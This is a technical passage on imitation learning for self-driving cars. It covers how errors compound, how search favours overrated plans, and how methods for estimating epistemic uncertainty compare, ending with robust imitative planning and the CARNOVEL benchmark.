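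A one-dimensional example shows how an error can grow. Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane and u the steering correction. In car A, the distance at the next step is 0.8x + u. Car B's steering is reversed, so its next distance is 0.8x − u. Without correction, both cars drift back to the centre. Car A's expert uses u = −0.5x and car B's expert uses u = +0.5x, and each correction reduces the distance to 0.3x. If the imitator uses B's rule in car A, the distance becomes 1.3x, and a deviation of one centimetre grows to 1.9 metres after 20 steps.

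If both experts always stay exactly in the centre, their recordings are identical, and the imitator cannot tell which car it is in. Here it could still play safe by never correcting. Simchowitz and colleagues built a family of systems with more dimensions in which this option is closed, because an imitator that does nothing would fit the demonstrations badly. They proved that for every learning method that returns a simple imitator, some member of the family makes the expected error in use at least proportional to

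1.05^H × ε_n

where H is the horizon and ε_n is an error that a suitable learner can achieve on the expert's own situations. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the imitator is. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

The theorem is striking because the systems look harmless. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die away exponentially both under the expert's control and with no control at all. The theorem covers imitators that are also smooth, that act on the current state alone, and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. The imitator learns only from the demonstrations, without knowing how the system responds to its actions. With that knowledge, it could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable.

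The construction no longer works if one of the restrictions on the imitator is dropped. In the simulations, ordinary imitation with squared error deteriorated badly. A diffusion policy did better, and better still with action chunking, which means executing actions in blocks of four or eight without new observations in between. Eventually, random control beat every learned policy on this system. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that even ordinary imitation can avoid the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible states, provided that the expert keeps the system stable. If the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops two of these remedies.

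These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues trained imitators at different horizons on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, and the gap to the expert did not grow with the horizon. The exponential result therefore shows that smooth demonstrations alone cannot guarantee against exponential error growth, but such growth should not be expected in every robot. A planner that follows several seconds of a plan before replanning may also gain some of the benefit of chunking, but in traffic it would react late to a pedestrian.

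### Why search picks overrated plans

A planner compares many plans and takes the one with the highest score. Each score is the plan's true value plus an error, so the chosen plan tends to be one whose error raises its score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is correct on average, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average.

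Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives the proof, which compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high, and its true value is at most as high. It is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the truly best option, whose overestimate averages zero. The errors need not be normal or independent.

The size of the effect does depend on such details. Suppose 100 equally good plans have scores with independent, normally distributed errors. Each error has a 0.993 probability of being below 2.46 standard deviations, so the probability that all 100 are below it is 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about one half. The largest error is 2.5 standard deviations on average. Smith and Winkler give averages of 0.85 for three options and 1.54 for ten. The average rises slowly with the number of plans, reaching only about 4.9 for a million, so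 the size of the errors usually matters much more than the number of plans.

Suppose the scores are log-densities, as in the deep imitative model. If their errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the planner overrates the chosen plan by 0.25 on average. If the standard deviation is 5, it overrates the plan by 12.5. Whether this does any harm depends on how much the true scores of good and bad plans differ. Suppose one plan goes round the central island of a roundabout, 99 plans cross it, and each of the 99 deserves a score 10 points lower. (This is roughly the penalty for moving a single position 2.2 metres off centre when σ is half a metre.) With a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring dangerous plan still scores almost 10 points below the safe one. With a standard deviation of 5, it scores on average 2.5 points above what the safe plan deserves. The safe plan's own score is also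 uncertain, so the planner chooses a dangerous plan about two times in three.

In practice, errors are rarely independent, because one network scores all the plans and similar plans share much of their error. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker will pick an overestimated option. If the errors always coincide, this falls to 50% and the average overestimate disappears. An error that raises every plan's score by the same amount also does no harm, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Errors are dangerous when they favour some plans over others. A planner that adjusts 40 two-dimensional positions step by step can reach many different plans, so shared errors are unlikely to remove the problem altogether.

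Real differences between the options reduce the optimizer's curse, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. They initially reported an average overestimate of 0.22 for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. In 2007 they corrected this to 0.54, after a reader's comments led them to an error in their simulation.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimates with scepticism and pull them towards a prior expectation. When both the prior and the errors are normal, the adjusted score is:

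m + (score − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here m and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the plans' merits before scoring, and σ is the standard deviation of the score's error. Take m = 0 and τ = 1. A plan across the island scores 3 with σ = 5, and a plan around it scores 1 with σ = 0.1. After adjustment, the scores are about 0.12 and 0.99, so the plan around the island ranks higher. If σ were the same for both plans, the formula would shrink both scores in the same proportion, and the dangerous plan across the island would still rank higher.

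The remedy therefore needs an estimate of how unreliable each plan's score is. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the required probabilities should come from, and a single imitative model doesn't supply them. Planners that score each plan with several models use the models' disagreement instead. For example, the worst-case rule assigns each plan the lowest score any of the models gives it.

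Search can still help a planner go beyond the demonstrations. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) describes a system that predicts a video of what would happen after each candidate robot action, then uses a vision-language model to rank the predicted outcomes. It outperformed imitation policies on new object layouts and new combinations of tasks. The imitation policies tended to reach for the places where objects had been in training, while the planner found the new ones. The prediction model can learn from other tasks how objects move, so the planner's scores may remain accurate for actions that no expert demonstrated. However, according to the paper's error analysis, trying more candidates reduces only the part of the error bound that comes from too coarse a search, and the errors of the video model and the ranking remain.

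Feedback and search can also worsen each other's errors. An overrated plan may take the car into a less familiar scene, where the scores are less reliable, and the planner then uses those scores to search for its next plan.

### Repairs that do not estimate uncertainty

Several groups have tried to make models that imitate experts robust without estimating the models' epistemic uncertainty. They change the demonstrations, the training objective or the controller that carries out the plan.

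In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale trained a network at Waymo, the self-driving car company, on 30 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving. With pure imitation, the car still made mistakes such as hitting or getting stuck behind a vehicle parked in a narrow street when it could have edged past. They therefore added artificial mistakes to the recordings. They shifted the middle of a recorded path by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. They gave these examples a tenth of the normal weight so that the network would not learn to swerve. They also added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, because the recordings contained no real collisions. Finally, they hid the car's past motion in half of the examples to discourage the network from simply continuing it.

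The resulting model drove a real car through turns, stop signs and traffic lights. The method counters feedback directly by supplying examples of recovery, which good driving rarely contains. This is consistent with the finding by Simchowitz and colleagues that widely spread demonstrations help. But the shifted examples still take place on recorded roads, so a network that had never seen a roundabout would learn only how to return to the middle of an ordinary lane. Bansal and colleagues also acknowledge that highly interactive situations such as merging may require reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards by trial and error.

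Another Waymo team tried this combination. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and maximised the sum of two terms:

expected reward in simulation + λ × log-likelihood of the demonstrations

The weight λ sets the importance of imitation. A simple reward penalises the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, and for leaving the road. The planner learns natural driving from demonstrations where they are plentiful and relies on the reward where they are scarce. On the most difficult test scenarios, the method reduced collisions and departures from the road by more than 38% compared with imitation alone. It also performed better than reinforcement learning alone, which swerved more and accelerated abruptly.

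A penalty for leaving the road has an advantage over imitation because it applies at a roundabout as well as in a street. But the car learns from the penalty only in scenes that the simulator contains. The network receives no reward after training, and its output in a completely new kind of scene is again an extrapolation. The simulator also replayed the recorded movements of other road users regardless of what the car did, so the method did not teach the car how drivers respond when it tries to merge. Lu and colleagues used segments of only ten seconds to limit the mismatch between the recorded movements and how people would have reacted.

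Robust control protects a plan while the vehicle carries it out. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) separate distribution shift caused by the imitator's own errors from shift caused by random disturbances, such as wind, and differences between the real system and its mathematical model. To reduce the imitator's errors, they train it to match both the expert's actions and the derivatives of those actions, which describe how the expert would respond to a small displacement. To compensate for the difference between model and reality, an inner controller repeatedly predicts the system's motion, compares the prediction with the measured motion, and corrects for the discrepancy.

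The combination guarantees mathematical limits on how far the system can stray from the expert's path, but only if the designers know the main part of the system's dynamics and the system remains stable under the expert when small disturbances occur. Demonstrations alone do not contain this information. The guarantee therefore does not conflict with the exponential result, whose learner knows neither the dynamics nor the expert's derivatives.

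Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, added the disturbances to the training. Their imitator learns to match the expert under the worst distribution of states within a fixed distance of each demonstrated path, and another term in the objective accounts for unsafe regions. The expert's actions away from the path are unknown, so the method estimates them from the derivatives on the path, but these estimates are good only near the path. They tested the method on a simulated drone flying through an uncertain environment with regions to avoid.

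This approach suits a drone in gusty wind or a car whose tyres grip less than expected, because the right path is still close to a demonstrated one. At an unfamiliar roundabout, the imitator's plan may itself be wrong, and the inner controller would then help the car follow it more accurately.

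## Methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty

The exact posterior over a network's weights is out of reach because of the denominator in Bayes' rule, p(D), which is the integral of p(D|θ) × p(θ) over every possible setting of the weights θ. A linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior has an exact formula for this integral. A network's weights act through many nonlinear layers, and no such formula exists. Brute force is hopeless too, since trying just two values for each of a million weights would take 2^1,000,000 evaluations. Prediction then needs a second integral, which averages the models' predictions over the posterior:

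p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

Some practical methods approximate the posterior over network weights with a few networks or a simple distribution around one network. Others use a single set of weights and either estimate uncertainty from an input's distance to the training data or train the network to output an uncertainty estimate.

### Deep ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains M networks of the same design on the same task, with five as the default. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the data in a different random order. Bagging, an older method, also gives each network its own resample of the dataset, drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Bagging made the results worse in the paper's experiments, so every network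 was trained on all the data.

At run time, every member processes the input and outputs a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m². The variance of the combined prediction has two parts:

total variance = average of the σ_m² + variance of the μ_m

The variance of an ensemble's prediction has two parts. The first is the average variance its members predict, which is aleatoric. The second is the disagreement between their predictions, which is the epistemic estimate. If the two members are the curves f and g from earlier, both with σ = 0.1, they both predict 1 at the recorded point x = 1, so the total variance is 0.01 and none of it comes from disagreement. At x = 5 they predict 5 and 35, so the disagreement term is 15² = 225 and the combined standard deviation is about 15. But if both members resembled f, the combined standard deviation at x = 5 would still be about 0.1.

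For a choice between classes, entropy takes the place of variance. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software package and benchmark, use this split:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + average divergence of the members from the average prediction

Suppose two models each give a left turn and a right turn a probability of 50%. The entropy of their average prediction is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If instead one model is certain of left and the other is certain of right, the average prediction and its entropy are the same, but the uncertainty is all epistemic.

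An ensemble of M networks needs M times as much computation for training and prediction, and M times as much storage. Hofman and colleagues needed about 3 hours to train a single ImageNet model and about 25 for an ensemble. A small ensemble also gives only a rough estimate of uncertainty. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, an NVIDIA comparison of networks that stand in for slow engineering simulations, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) calculate that a standard deviation estimated from five independent Gaussian samples has a relative error of about 35%.

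It is debatable whether an ensemble approximates the posterior. It gives equal weight to several good fits, and nothing ensures that training finds each kind of fit in proportion to its posterior probability. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks and pointed out that even the exact posterior can give unreasonable uncertainty estimates if the prior is poor.

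### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a common way to prevent overfitting. At each training step it switches off a random selection of the network's units. Engineers normally disable it after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on. They pass the same input through the network T times, with different units switched off each time, and use the resulting predictions as if they came from T different models:

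total variance = 1/τ + variance of the T predictions

Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout amounts to fitting an approximate posterior for a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model of functions. The variance of the predictions estimates epistemic uncertainty, and the term 1/τ is a noise level that is the same for every input.

One extrapolation test used about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, Hawaii. Far beyond the data, a network with dropout disabled confidently predicted a senseless value. With dropout left on, the same network's prediction was also senseless but had a wide spread.

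Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, which can be any network already trained with dropout. It takes extra computation at run time because each input goes through the network many times. Tangsali and colleagues use 20 passes per input, and Hofman and colleagues use 100. The passes can run in parallel.

The spread of predictions under Monte Carlo dropout depends less on the training data than the theory suggests. With dropout only in the last layer, the output is a sum of contributions a₁, a₂, …, each kept independently with probability p. Its variance is p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared contributions, which has no term for how many demonstrations resembled the input. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues object that a posterior must depend on the training data, whereas engineers often set the dropout rate by hand. They find it more plausible to interpret dropout as an ensemble whose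 members share weights.

### Laplace approximations

A Laplace approximation turns one trained network into a distribution over networks:

1. Train the network as usual to find the most probable weights, θ*.
2. Compute the curvature of the negative log-posterior at θ*, meaning its matrix of second derivatives.
3. Invert this matrix to get a covariance Σ, and treat the posterior as a Gaussian with centre θ* and covariance Σ.

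With a single weight, the variance is the reciprocal of the curvature, so a curvature of 100 gives a variance of 0.01. If the data barely constrain the weight, the curvature is low and the variance is large. For example, a curvature of 0.01 gives a variance of 100.

At run time, the variance of the network's output is v = dᵀΣd, where d holds the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. In a two-class classifier, v lowers the confidence. If f is the raw score, the confidence is approximately

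logistic( |f| / √(1 + πv/8) ), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A score of 4 gives 98% confidence if v = 0, but only 65% if v = 100.

For a million weights, the curvature matrix has a trillion entries, so engineers simplify it or apply the method to the last layer alone. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that the last layer is enough to change the behaviour that Hein's earlier theorem describes, in which confidence rises towards 100% as the input is scaled up. Let φ be the features that enter the last layer, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of that layer's weights. The score becomes

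z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

Far along a ray, the features grow in proportion to the scaling factor α. The numerator grows in proportion to α, and so does the square root, so their ratio levels off. The limiting confidence is at most

logistic( ‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8) )

where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ and λ is the smallest variance that Σ has in any direction. With ‖μ‖ = 2 and λ = 4, confidence far away cannot exceed 83%. With λ = 0.01, the bound is so close to 100% that it excludes nothing in practice.

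Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, acknowledge that the bound on confidence far from the training data can be loose. They add a term whose variance grows with the cube of the distance from the data. The classifier then gives every class the same probability far from the data, while its predictions near the data are unchanged.

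In the first paper's tests on pairs of image classes, ordinary classifiers had an average confidence of at least 98.8% on random noise multiplied by 100. The last-layer method reduced this to between 51% and 68%, but it also lowered confidence on familiar images, from 96% to 76% for the CIFAR-10 pair. The test favoured the method because the researchers had set the width of the prior partly by how much it raised the network's uncertainty on noise images.

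The theorem covers only two classes, and the tests with more classes include a clear failure. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method left a ten-class digit classifier 99.9% confident, while a version covering all layers reduced its confidence to 56%. However, the last-layer version is much faster than the all-layer version. It took 1.7 seconds to make predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with about 150 for the all-layer version and 1.2 for the plain network.

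### Distance from the training data

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions rather than weights. Its kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together, and usually decreases with the distance between them. The epistemic variance at a new input x has an exact formula:

v(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k

- k(x, x) is the variance at x before any data arrive.
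- k, on its own, is the list of kernel values between x and each training input.
- K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. It prevents near-duplicates from counting as independent evidence.
- s² is the noise variance of the training outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

The second term is the uncertainty that the data remove. Take one training point, a noise variance of 0.01 and the kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two inputs. The formula reduces to v = 1 − exp(−d²)/1.01:

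| Distance from the training point | Variance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.9999 |

Once the kernel is fixed, a Gaussian process's predictive variance depends only on where the inputs lie, not on the training outputs. Far from the training data, the variance therefore returns to its prior value, whatever the model predicts there.

The matrix K has a row and a column for every training example, so the 60,701 training scenes from Town01 give it 3.7 billion entries. The time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of scenes. Raw distance between laser scans is also a poor measure of similarity, because shifting the car slightly changes many cells of the grid while the scene stays the same. Tangsali and colleagues therefore apply the Gaussian process to the features that a network computes, and replace the full dataset with a smaller set of representative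 points. Their method needs one trained network and one pass per input, but training is more complicated.

The network may discard the differences between a new situation and a familiar one. If it gives a roundabout the same features as an ordinary bend, the distance between them is zero and the variance stays low. A spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) limits how far each layer can stretch distances, so that distances between features roughly reflect distances between inputs. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) uses a similar constraint, fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, and treats low density as a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

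### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs the parameters of a distribution over predictions in one forward pass. For K classes, it outputs a positive number α_k per class, which works like a count of evidence. The predicted probability of class k is α_k divided by the sum of the α's, and the epistemic uncertainty is K divided by the same sum. For a coin, α = (1, 1) and α = (500, 500) both give heads a probability of 1/2, but the uncertainty is 1 in the first case and 0.002 in the second. The output therefore distinguishes ignorance about the coin from knowledge that it is fair.

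In *ELLIPSE*, Dong, Chung and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to a robot that climbs stairs. Their network takes a laser scan and predicts a series of waypoints, each with a Student-t distribution, which resembles a Gaussian with heavier tails. They chose this method over an ensemble because an ensemble needs several passes, which would slow the robot down.

The network learns its evidence counts from the same demonstrations as its predictions, and no demonstration shows what the count should be on an unfamiliar staircase. Dong and colleagues warn that the waypoints can be badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs without a matching rise in uncertainty. In their tests, the uncertainty matched the errors on the training data but was too small on the test data. They therefore generated scans from viewpoints near the demonstrated path and rescaled the uncertainty using held-out data. The rescaling assumes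 that errors in use will be about as large as errors on the held-out data.

### Whole plans and models that build them in steps

If half of the plans that a model samples at a T-junction end 10 metres to the left and half end 10 metres to the right, the variance of the endpoints is 100 square metres. This spread is aleatoric because the demonstrations support both turns. A car that stopped whenever its sampled plans differed this much would stop at every such junction. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) likewise classifies the spread as aleatoric when demonstrators solve a robot task in several valid ways.

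If the models provide densities, each ensemble member can compute log q(y|x; θ) for the same plan, and the variance of these values measures the disagreement about that plan. If two members assign log-densities of −20 and −21 to a left turn, the variance is 0.25, and it can be just as low for the right turn. If they assign −20 and −120 to a plan that crosses a traffic island, the variance is 2,500. Filos and colleagues use this variance in their driving planner.

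Diffusion and flow models, which are common in current robot policies, do not supply a plan's density directly. A flow model starts from random noise y₀ and moves it towards a plan in small steps:

y_{i+1} = y_i + Δt × u(y_i, t_i, x)

Here u is a velocity the network computes, t_i is the stage of the process and Δt is the step size. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) measures disagreement by adding up the weighted differences between ensemble members' velocities over the steps. Different starting noise can lead to different valid plans even when the members agree, for example if they all turn left from one starting noise and right from another. The same paper adapts DECU, a measure for diffusion models that compares the members' denoising predictions at a single intermediate step.

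A Laplace approximation can estimate epistemic uncertainty without an ensemble. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) describes an earlier method, BayesDiff, which puts a Gaussian posterior on the network's last layer and propagates the mean and variance of the partly generated sample through every sampling step. The final variance is the uncertainty estimate.

Another option is to compare finished plans that started from the same noise. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this with slightly altered copies of one network. Fixing the noise removes much of the variation between valid plans, but probably not all of it. If the noise lies near the boundary between turning left and turning right, a tiny change in the weights could switch the plan from one turn to the other.

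Adding a variance output to a single flow model does not isolate epistemic uncertainty. *LM-X* (2026) trains a robot model to predict a variance for each velocity and states this limitation. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a small network that generates two-dimensional actions. The network's velocities depart from their simplest pattern both when an observation allows several correct actions and when the observation is unfamiliar, so a score that measures only the size of the departure might not distinguish the two cases.

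### How the methods compare

Hofman and colleagues tested 23 methods on image classifiers to see whether epistemic uncertainty was higher for images from outside the training distribution. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For ImageNet, the near shifts (SSB-hard and NINCO) consist of objects outside the 1,000 training classes, many of which look similar to objects in those classes. The far shifts consist of photographs of textures and iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals.

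| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Laplace | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
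| Evidential | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |

On ImageNet, the ensemble outperforms a single network by 0.041 on far shifts but only 0.006 on near ones. This is discouraging for driving, since a roundabout with ordinary kerbs and lane markings is arguably a near shift. On CIFAR-10, however, the ensemble's advantage is larger on near shifts. The ImageNet comparison may also understate the benefit of ensembles, because all ten members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through randomness in later training.

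The credal wrapper uses the same trained networks as the ensemble, with no extra training. It records the lowest and highest probability that the members give each class, and measures how much the entropy could vary within those limits. The resulting score beats the usual ensemble score in all four columns, so the formula matters as well as the models. Dropout and the evidential network never clearly beat the single network, and usually do worse.

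In a second test, based on the idea that relevant data reduce epistemic uncertainty, Hofman and colleagues used each method to choose which examples to label next. On one synthetic tabular dataset, an ensemble averaged 78.3% accuracy over the rounds when it used epistemic uncertainty to select examples and 85.7% when it used total uncertainty. A single network with randomly chosen examples reached 87.5%. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble did equally well with either kind of uncertainty and beat the single network. Hofman and colleagues suggest that the estimates may be at fault rather than the principle.

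Tangsali and colleagues' tests are closer to planning because their networks predict continuous quantities. They trained networks to predict the airflow forces on fastback cars, then tested them on notchbacks, which have a similar rear, and estate cars, which differ more. On notchbacks, the AUROC was close to chance for every method, at 0.56 for the ensemble and 0.45 for both dropout and the Gaussian process. On estate cars, it rose to 0.88 for the ensemble, 0.65 for dropout and 0.68 for the Gaussian process. In another test, with aircraft wing sections at angles outside the training range, the Gaussian process reached 0.91 and dropout 0.77.

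Even the ensemble's uncertainty rose too little. From fastbacks to estate cars, its pressure error increased by 35%, but its predicted standard deviation increased by only 11%. Engineers often correct such estimates by multiplying them by a constant fitted on familiar data. But this scales the uncertainty for both kinds of car in the same proportion, so the predicted standard deviation would still increase by only 11%.

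## Choosing plans with several models: robust imitative planning

Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not determine what a car should do at an unfamiliar roundabout. The car must act within the next second, and braking hard in traffic may be the worst choice. Filos and colleagues therefore use several models both to detect unfamiliar scenes and to choose a plan. Their method, robust imitative planning (RIP), keeps the deep imitative model of Rhinehart and colleagues but changes how the planner scores a plan.

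### From several scores to one plan

Like the single-model planner, RIP relies on a route planner and a controller, and it assumes that the car knows its own position accurately. The method works as follows:

1. Train K imitative models on random resamples of the same demonstrations.
2. Start with a random plan y and compute its log-density log q(y|x; θ_k) under each model k.
3. Combine the K scores into one number.
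4. Add the goal term, log p(G|y).
5. Compute how the total changes with each position in the plan, and shift the positions in the direction that raises it.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with the shifted plan, then pass the result to the controller.

In symbols, the planner looks for

y* = argmax over y of [ C( log q(y|x; θ₁), …, log q(y|x; θ_K) ) + log p(G|y) ]

where C is the combining rule. Filos and colleagues compare three rules:

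- The worst-case rule takes the lowest of the K scores. It comes from robust control, which prepares for the worst of the possibilities that the data leave open.
- The averaging rule takes the mean of the K scores.
- The best-case rule takes the highest of the K scores. It serves as an experimental control, since it uses several models but ignores their warnings.

With a single model, all three rules reduce to the original planner. The goal term is the same for every model, so adding it before or after the combination gives the same result.

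The averaging rule also lets every model influence each shift of the plan, while the worst-case rule uses only the model that gives the plan the lowest score. If that score is low because the plan runs too close to the left kerb, the search moves the plan to the right until another model gives the lowest score, which then determines the direction. The search can stop at a plan that no small shift improves, even if a better plan exists elsewhere.

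A separate quantity measures how far the models disagree about a plan:

u(y) = variance of log q(y|x; θ_k) over the K models

The planner uses this variance as a warning, not to choose a plan. An adaptive version of the method uses it to decide when to query a human.

### Three plans under three models

Suppose a car reaches a roundabout and has three candidate plans. Plan y1 goes straight across the central island, y2 goes round it the wrong way, and y3 goes round it correctly. The upper part of the table shows made-up log-densities for these plans under three models, and the lower part shows the results of combining them.

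| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −1 | −18 | −4 |
| Model 2 | −20 | −1 | −5 |
| Model 3 | −12 | −15 | −4 |
| Worst case | −20 | −18 | −5 |
| Average of the logs | −11 | −11.3 | −4.3 |
| Best case | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Log of the average probability | −2.1 | −2.1 | −4.2 |
| Variance u(y) | 60.7 | 54.9 | 0.2 |

A planner that used only model 1 would drive across the island, and one that used only model 2 would turn the wrong way. The worst-case and averaging rules both choose y3, which no model scores badly. The best-case rule chooses y1 or y2, because each scores −1 under one model.

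The row for the average probability is surprising because this average also chooses y1, narrowly over y2. It is the usual Bayesian prediction described in the previous section, which averages the models' probabilities, weighted by the posterior. With equal weights, y1 gets (e⁻¹ + e⁻²⁰ + e⁻¹²)/3, or about 0.12, and y3 gets about 0.014. Almost all of y1's average comes from model 1, and the near-zero probabilities from the other two models hardly affect it.

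In general, averaging the models' probabilities gives nearly the same ranking as the best-case rule. An average of K probabilities is between the largest one divided by K and the largest one, so its logarithm is at most log K below the best-case score. That gap is at most 1.1 for three models and 1.4 for four, which is small when the log-densities of a 40-position plan can differ between models by tens or hundreds.

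Filos and colleagues average the logarithms of the probabilities, although they present their rule as the standard Bayesian average. This amounts to a geometric mean of the probabilities, as one of their tables states. A logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so one very low probability can outweigh several high ones. Part of the rule's caution therefore comes from averaging logarithms instead of probabilities. In a 2019 workshop paper, Tigas and colleagues label the averaged logs "Bayes' Optimal" and list the log of the summed probabilities as a baseline, "Soft Optimistic".

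Filos and colleagues suggest a Bayesian defence of averaging the logs, in which log q is treated as a utility, meaning a measure of how good the plan is if model k is right. The average over the models is then the plan's expected utility, which is the quantity to maximise in Bayesian decision theory. But the paper offers little argument, beyond convenience, for using the logarithm of a plan's density as its value.

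The paper's opening example does not show the difference between the two averages. Three models each assign probabilities to the same three plans: (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The worst-case rule chooses the safe third plan because its lowest probability is 0.3, compared with 0.2 for the first plan and 0.1 for the second. The ordinary average also chooses the third plan, which averages 0.40, compared with 0.37 for the first and 0.23 for the second.

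### How the rules change the search

Search tends to find plans whose scores are too high, so we should also compare how well the rules guard against this. In the earlier roundabout example, one plan goes round the island and 99 plans cross it, each of which should score 10 points lower than the safe plan. Suppose that the errors in the scores have a standard deviation of 5 and are independent between plans and between models. The table gives the probability that the planner chooses a plan that crosses the island. In the first column, all the models score the safe plan correctly. In the second, their errors on the safe plan are as large as on the other plans.

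| Planner | Errors on dangerous plans only | Errors on all plans |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 90% | 68% |
| Four models, best case | over 99.9% | 47% |
| Four models, averaged logs | 0.3% | 8% |
| Four models, worst case | 0.003% | 29% |

In the first column, a dangerous plan wins only if its score is more than 10 points (two standard deviations) too high. One model makes an error that large on about one plan in 44. The worst-case rule fails only if all four models make such an error on the same plan, which happens for about one plan in 3.7 million.

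The worst-case rule does much worse in the second column because it also takes the lowest of four scores for the safe plan, so a single large error can make that plan look bad. Averaging halves the errors on every plan and does better. The worst-case rule is therefore the better choice when the models agree about the safe plan and disagree about the dangerous ones, as they do in the table of three plans.

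All of these figures depend on the models making independent errors. If all four models overrate a plan by the same amount, its combined score will be too high by that amount under every rule.

### Predicting real traffic in Boston and Singapore

Filos and colleagues first tested RIP on nuScenes, a public dataset of real driving. The planner had to predict the path a vehicle took in 2,073 scenes from Boston and 1,189 from Singapore. No goals were available, so the planner maximised only the combined score of the imitative models, starting from 50 random plans in each scene. The main measure was the average distance in metres between the predicted and actual positions.

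| Planner | Boston | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Single deep imitative model | 3.64 | 3.82 |
| Best case | 3.53 | 3.57 |
| Averaged logs | 3.39 | 3.48 |
| Worst case | 3.29 | 3.43 |

The worst-case rule reduced the error by about 10% in both cities, and the reported standard errors are at most 0.05 metres. The distance between the final positions fell by a similar proportion, from 8.22 to 7.45 metres in Boston and from 8.91 to 8.09 in Singapore.

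Part of this improvement must come from having several models to choose from, rather than from caution. The best-case rule ignores any model that rates a plan poorly, yet it accounts for 0.25 of the 0.39 metres gained in Singapore and 0.11 of the 0.35 metres gained in Boston.

RIP also beat three earlier prediction methods, the best of which had an error of 3.87 metres. That comparison is rougher, because Filos and colleagues copied the earlier methods' errors from another paper and list the same values for both cities.

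The test provides little evidence about unfamiliar scenes. The challenge fixed the split between training and test data, and Filos and colleagues acknowledge that they could not introduce a distribution shift. The predictions also had no effect on what happened next, so the test does not measure how one mistake leads to another.

### Unfamiliar roads in a simulator

Filos and colleagues built a benchmark called CARNOVEL in the CARLA simulator to test driving under distribution shift. It has 27 tasks, each with a fixed start and destination. Seven involve abnormal turns (turns that are not right-angled), eleven belong to a group called BusyTown, four are on hills and five are at roundabouts. All the planners learned from an autopilot's demonstrations in Town01. The autopilot drove without random disturbances to its steering, so it had few chances to show how to recover from a mistake.

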